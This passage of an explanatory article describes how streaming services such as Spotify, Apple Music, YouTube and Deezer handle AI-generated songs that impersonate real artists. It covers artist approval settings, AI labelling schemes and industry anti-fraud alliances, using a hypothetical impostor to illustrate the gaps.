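A stricter setting, "Block releases", keeps a song off the artist's page until the team approves it. That could delay Dunn's real singles too, since approval can take up to 24 hours. Spotify therefore gives artists who use this setting an artist key, a code they can share with distributors they trust. DistroKid tells its customers that a song delivered with the key needs no further approval, while one without it waits in a list. If Ben got hold of Dunn's key, his fake would skip approval, so Spotify tells artists never to post their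 keys publicly and will replace a leaked key.

When testing began, Spotify's default was not to list an artist on a release that needed approval unless the artist approved it. It recommended the feature to artists who had common names, had repeatedly received wrong releases or weren't actively putting out music. Spotify reversed this default during testing. *Spotify Opens Artist Profile Protection to All Artists* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the company worked with thousands of artists to make the feature easier to use without disrupting release schedules.

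The new default is more convenient for busy artists but protects dormant ones much less. If Here We Go Magic had turned the feature on and then stopped reading the emails, the original rules would have kept "Water Spring Mountain" off the band's page, but it would appear there under the present default.

Houghton says any artist can choose manual approval. But Hans, writing a day later, says Spotify was still testing "Block releases" with a limited group, which matches Spotify's own instructions. So at the end of 2026, every artist can remove a fake after an alert, but only some can keep fakes off their page by default.

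### What the feature doesn't cover

Hans lists several gaps in the feature. It works only on Spotify, so "Late Trains" could still appear under Dunn's name on Apple Music, Deezer or YouTube Music. Some distributors' releases aren't eligible for removal, and the artist key doesn't work with every distributor. A rejected song can stay on Spotify under other artists' names. Spotify doesn't say in its instructions what happens to a song that lists only Dunn, the situation that led to a second Sweet Enoughs page.

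Fakes that have been up for more than 28 days have to be reported through the ordinary complaint forms. This is a problem for neglected pages, where a song can go unnoticed for months. Hans gives the example of Moke, a band that stopped some time ago but whose page still gets new releases by AI acts.

The feature also depends on the name in the metadata. If Ben released "Late Trains" in Dunn's cloned voice but under his own name, her team would get no alert. A lookalike name on a separate page, such as King Lizard Wizard, wouldn't trigger one either. Someone also has to manage the artist's page, and there may be no one doing that if the musician died decades ago.

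### How the services compare

Spotify calls itself the first and only streaming service to give artists this much control, Houghton reports. Bushey (2026), in *Spotify unleashes new feature to tackle surge of AI-generated music*, writes that Apple Music and YouTube Music have similar tools. Their complaint forms or matching software may be similar, but Ormella's experience suggests the services still differ. She welcomed Spotify's feature, but Chow notes that the problem persists on other services.

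The services' rules also target different things. Spotify has said since September 2025 that it allows imitations of a singer's voice only with the singer's permission. YouTube announced in November 2023 that record companies could ask it to remove AI songs that mimic an artist's singing or rapping voice. In deciding, it would consider whether the video was reporting on or criticising the imitation. Deezer focuses on how a track was made, automatically tagging fully AI-generated music and excluding it from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists.

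Apple tells labels and distributors to prohibit bots in their own policies. Apple's *Measuring Impact* puts manipulated plays on Apple Music at well below 1%, but that figure doesn't measure how many impersonations the service carries.

| Service | Imitation and complaints | Checks and labels for new music | Recommendations and royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Requires the singer's permission for a cloned voice; artists can remove their name from a release | Voluntary AI credits; a badge for AI personas | Keeps some spam out of recommendations; pays no recording royalties below 1,000 plays a year |
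| Apple Music | Takes complaints from artists with a verified page | Reports that over a third of uploads are "100% AI" | Withholds payment for plays it considers fraudulent |
| YouTube | Record companies can request removal of a cloned singing voice | Matches uploads with known recordings; requires uploaders to disclose realistic AI content | Copyright owners can claim advertising money from matching videos |
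| Deezer | Can detect AI music, which doesn't show whether the artist agreed | Tags fully AI-generated tracks automatically | Keeps tagged tracks out of recommendations; excludes fraudulent plays from royalties |

Deezer's approach works without waiting for a complaint, but it doesn't target impersonation. Spotify's rule about permission targets impersonation, though someone has to tell Spotify when permission is missing.

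Removing a track from recommendations is a weaker measure than deleting it. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks from the service in a year. In October 2026, it said it had taken 50 million tracks out of recommendations. Holt (2026) points out in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* that this does not necessarily mean Spotify deleted them. Neither total is a count of impersonations. A fake removed only from recommendations shouldn't appear in Release Radar, but fans could still find it on the artist's page.

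### Labels for AI music

Services can learn that a song involves AI from the person who uploads it, or they can look for evidence in the audio.

Spotify relies partly on uploaders' own disclosures, and in August 2026 it began asking artists to say whether they were human or AI (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*). Listeners can also flag AI songs and keep them out of their own recommendations. In mid-September, the company planned to start adding an "AI Persona" badge to AI profiles posing as human artists (Gomez Sarmiento, 2026, *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*). The badge suits made-up bands but wouldn't help with a fake song on Dunn's page, because she is a real person and the page is hers.

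Deezer's automatic tags depend on the accuracy of its detector rather than on honest disclosure. Song generators can supply another kind of evidence by marking their output. In September 2026, Suno's chief executive wrote in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* (Shulman, 2026) that the company had recently introduced watermarking and fingerprinting to identify its songs on other services. A watermark is a signal in the audio that software can read but listeners aren't meant to notice. Shulman also announced download limits to prevent people from sending songs to streaming services in bulk. The watermark or fingerprint could expose a Suno song that Ben had declared to be human-made if a distributor or service checked for it. None of these measures would affect a song he made with an open model on his own computer.

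The record industry wants the same labels everywhere. On 10 July 2026, IFPI and seven other organisations proposed a voluntary scheme with two categories, set out in IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026):

- "AI-Generated" means that generative AI made all or most of the creative elements of the recording.
- "AI-Assisted" means that humans substantially created the recording and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments, but used generative AI for some expressive elements.

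The backers include the Recording Industry Association of America, groups representing independent labels, the Grammys and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. None of them is a streaming service, so the scheme depends on the services' cooperation. It covers sound recordings but not lyrics, compositions, music videos or cover art. If Ben used AI to write the lyrics of "Late Trains" but recorded everything himself, the song would not need a label.

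The categories don't clearly cover voice conversion. Ben sang the lead vocal and may have played the instruments, so he could argue that his song is only "AI-Assisted", even though software replaced the most recognisable part of his voice with Dunn's. More detailed rules could settle which label applies, but neither label would show whether Dunn had agreed. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, supported the scheme but called transparency "only the beginning", and said AI shouldn't imitate artists without consent and fair pay.

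### Why an impostor won't tick the box

An uploader who wants listeners to believe that Dunn sang "Late Trains" has nothing to gain from labeling it as AI-generated. Disclosure might also lead to fewer recommendations. Voluntary labels will therefore mostly appear on music by people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

AI labels could even make an undisclosed fake more believable. If listeners get used to seeing them, some may take a missing label as a sign that a person made the recording.

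A disclosure rule can still help with enforcement. Suppose Ben declares that "Late Trains" contains no AI and a distributor then finds Suno's watermark in it. The distributor has evidence that he lied. If its contract requires honest answers, it can reject the song without deciding how closely the voice resembles Dunn's. A service could also hold the song and ask Dunn's team about it. A detector's score would be weaker evidence than a watermark because detectors make mistakes, so it would be fairer to let the uploader respond before closing their account.

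Honest labels also reduce the amount of music that needs checking. Deezer received 90,000 AI tracks on a busy day in June 2026. If uploaders had disclosed 60,000 of them, to use a hypothetical figure, Deezer would have had 30,000 undeclared ones left to find. Even partial disclosure would help a service decide where to look. A disclosed track can still be an impersonation if it uses somebody's name or voice without permission.

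### The Streaming Integrity Initiative

In September 2026, Sony, Universal and other music companies formed a group to stop people from inflating play counts for royalties, according to Law360's *Sony, Universal Join Push Against Music Streaming Fraud*. IFPI launched it as the Streaming Integrity Initiative. It targets streaming fraud, but its commitments could also make impersonation harder. Houghton lists five:

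- verify customers' identities and their rights to the music
- check releases for copyright infringement, false metadata and AI-related risks before delivery
- investigate suspicious jumps in plays and act against repeat offenders
- share information about offenders where the law allows
- regularly audit and improve their anti-fraud systems

The second half of the first commitment matters most for "Late Trains", because Ben would struggle to prove he had the right to release music as Carla Dunn. Sharing information would also make it harder for him to move to another member after one banned him.

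The group's 24 supporters include all three major record companies. Sony also owns two other members, The Orchard and AWAL, while Universal owns Virgin Music Group and Warner owns ADA, so at least seven of the 24 supporters are the three majors or companies they own. The other 17 are CD Baby, RouteNote, Symphonic, Too Lost, Ditto Music, HYBE, Merlin, FUGA, Revelator, IDOL, Redeye, GoDigital, CmdShft, Secretly Distribution, InnerCat Music Group, Absolute Label Services and the trade association IMPALA.

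DistroKid, Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore, UnitedMasters, LANDR, Amuse and several other distributors had not joined at the launch. DistroKid alone handles an estimated 30% to 40% of new music worldwide, so an impostor banned by every member could still turn to a major distributor. Universal sued DistroKid the same week, which probably didn't make it more willing to join.

No streaming service is on the list either, although the group says on its campaign site, Keep Music Sound, that services and distributors must act together. Some of the absent companies belong to an older alliance, Music Fights Fraud. Its founding members in 2023 included Spotify, Amazon Music, DistroKid and TuneCore, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe, EMPIRE, Spotify, Amazon Music and more team up*. CD Baby and Symphonic have joined both groups and could in principle pass warnings between them. But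 membership alone evidently doesn't solve the problem, because strangers were still getting songs onto real artists' pages three years after Music Fights Fraud began.

### Who should do the work?

The services have a reasonable case for not inspecting every song by hand. Spotify's 75 million removals averaged about 205,000 a day, and those were only the songs it had identified as spam. Ownership is also hard for a service to judge, because artists share names, bands split up, and a complaint may come from one side of a business dispute. If a service removed every song on request, anybody with access to an artist's page could sabotage a former partner's release.

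Blocking songs by default would also delay some legitimate releases. A musician who overlooked an approval email might miss a release date she had advertised for months. A dead jazz musician's recordings may belong to several companies with the right to reissue them, and there may be no single person to approve the releases. Spotify's reversal of its default probably prevented many such delays.

This leaves artists with a lot of unpaid work. Dunn's team has to turn on the feature, read the alerts and respond within 28 days, then search every other service for the same fake. The Sweet Enoughs had to complain repeatedly about songs they hadn't made, while Ben's equivalent only had to fill in a form. In a clip Fantano quoted on The Needle Drop, a YouTuber called Tank the Tech said he had signed up with a distributor and submitted an AI song to someone else's page in under ten minutes. Bender's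 petition on the subject drew 24,000 signatures.

Record industry leaders partly agree with the artists. Oakley and Glazier write in *End Streaming Fraud* that fraudsters exploit gaps in the platforms' protections and elsewhere in the supply chain. The criticism is fair, even though labels have an interest in blaming the platforms, because the fake on Lathe of Heaven's page got past four services and a distributor.

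The services' arguments justify caution about deleting songs more than they justify publishing doubtful ones on an artist's page. Spotify knows which company delivers each release, so it could let songs from an artist's usual distributors through and hold only those sent to an established page by a new one, until the artist's team replied. If 1% of the 170,000 daily deliveries were held, which is a guess, artists would have 1,700 questions a day to answer in total. Artists who had just changed distributors would face a short delay. Most working musicians could answer with one click, but estates and inactive bands would need a different arrangement, perhaps with new songs on a separate page until somebody confirmed them.
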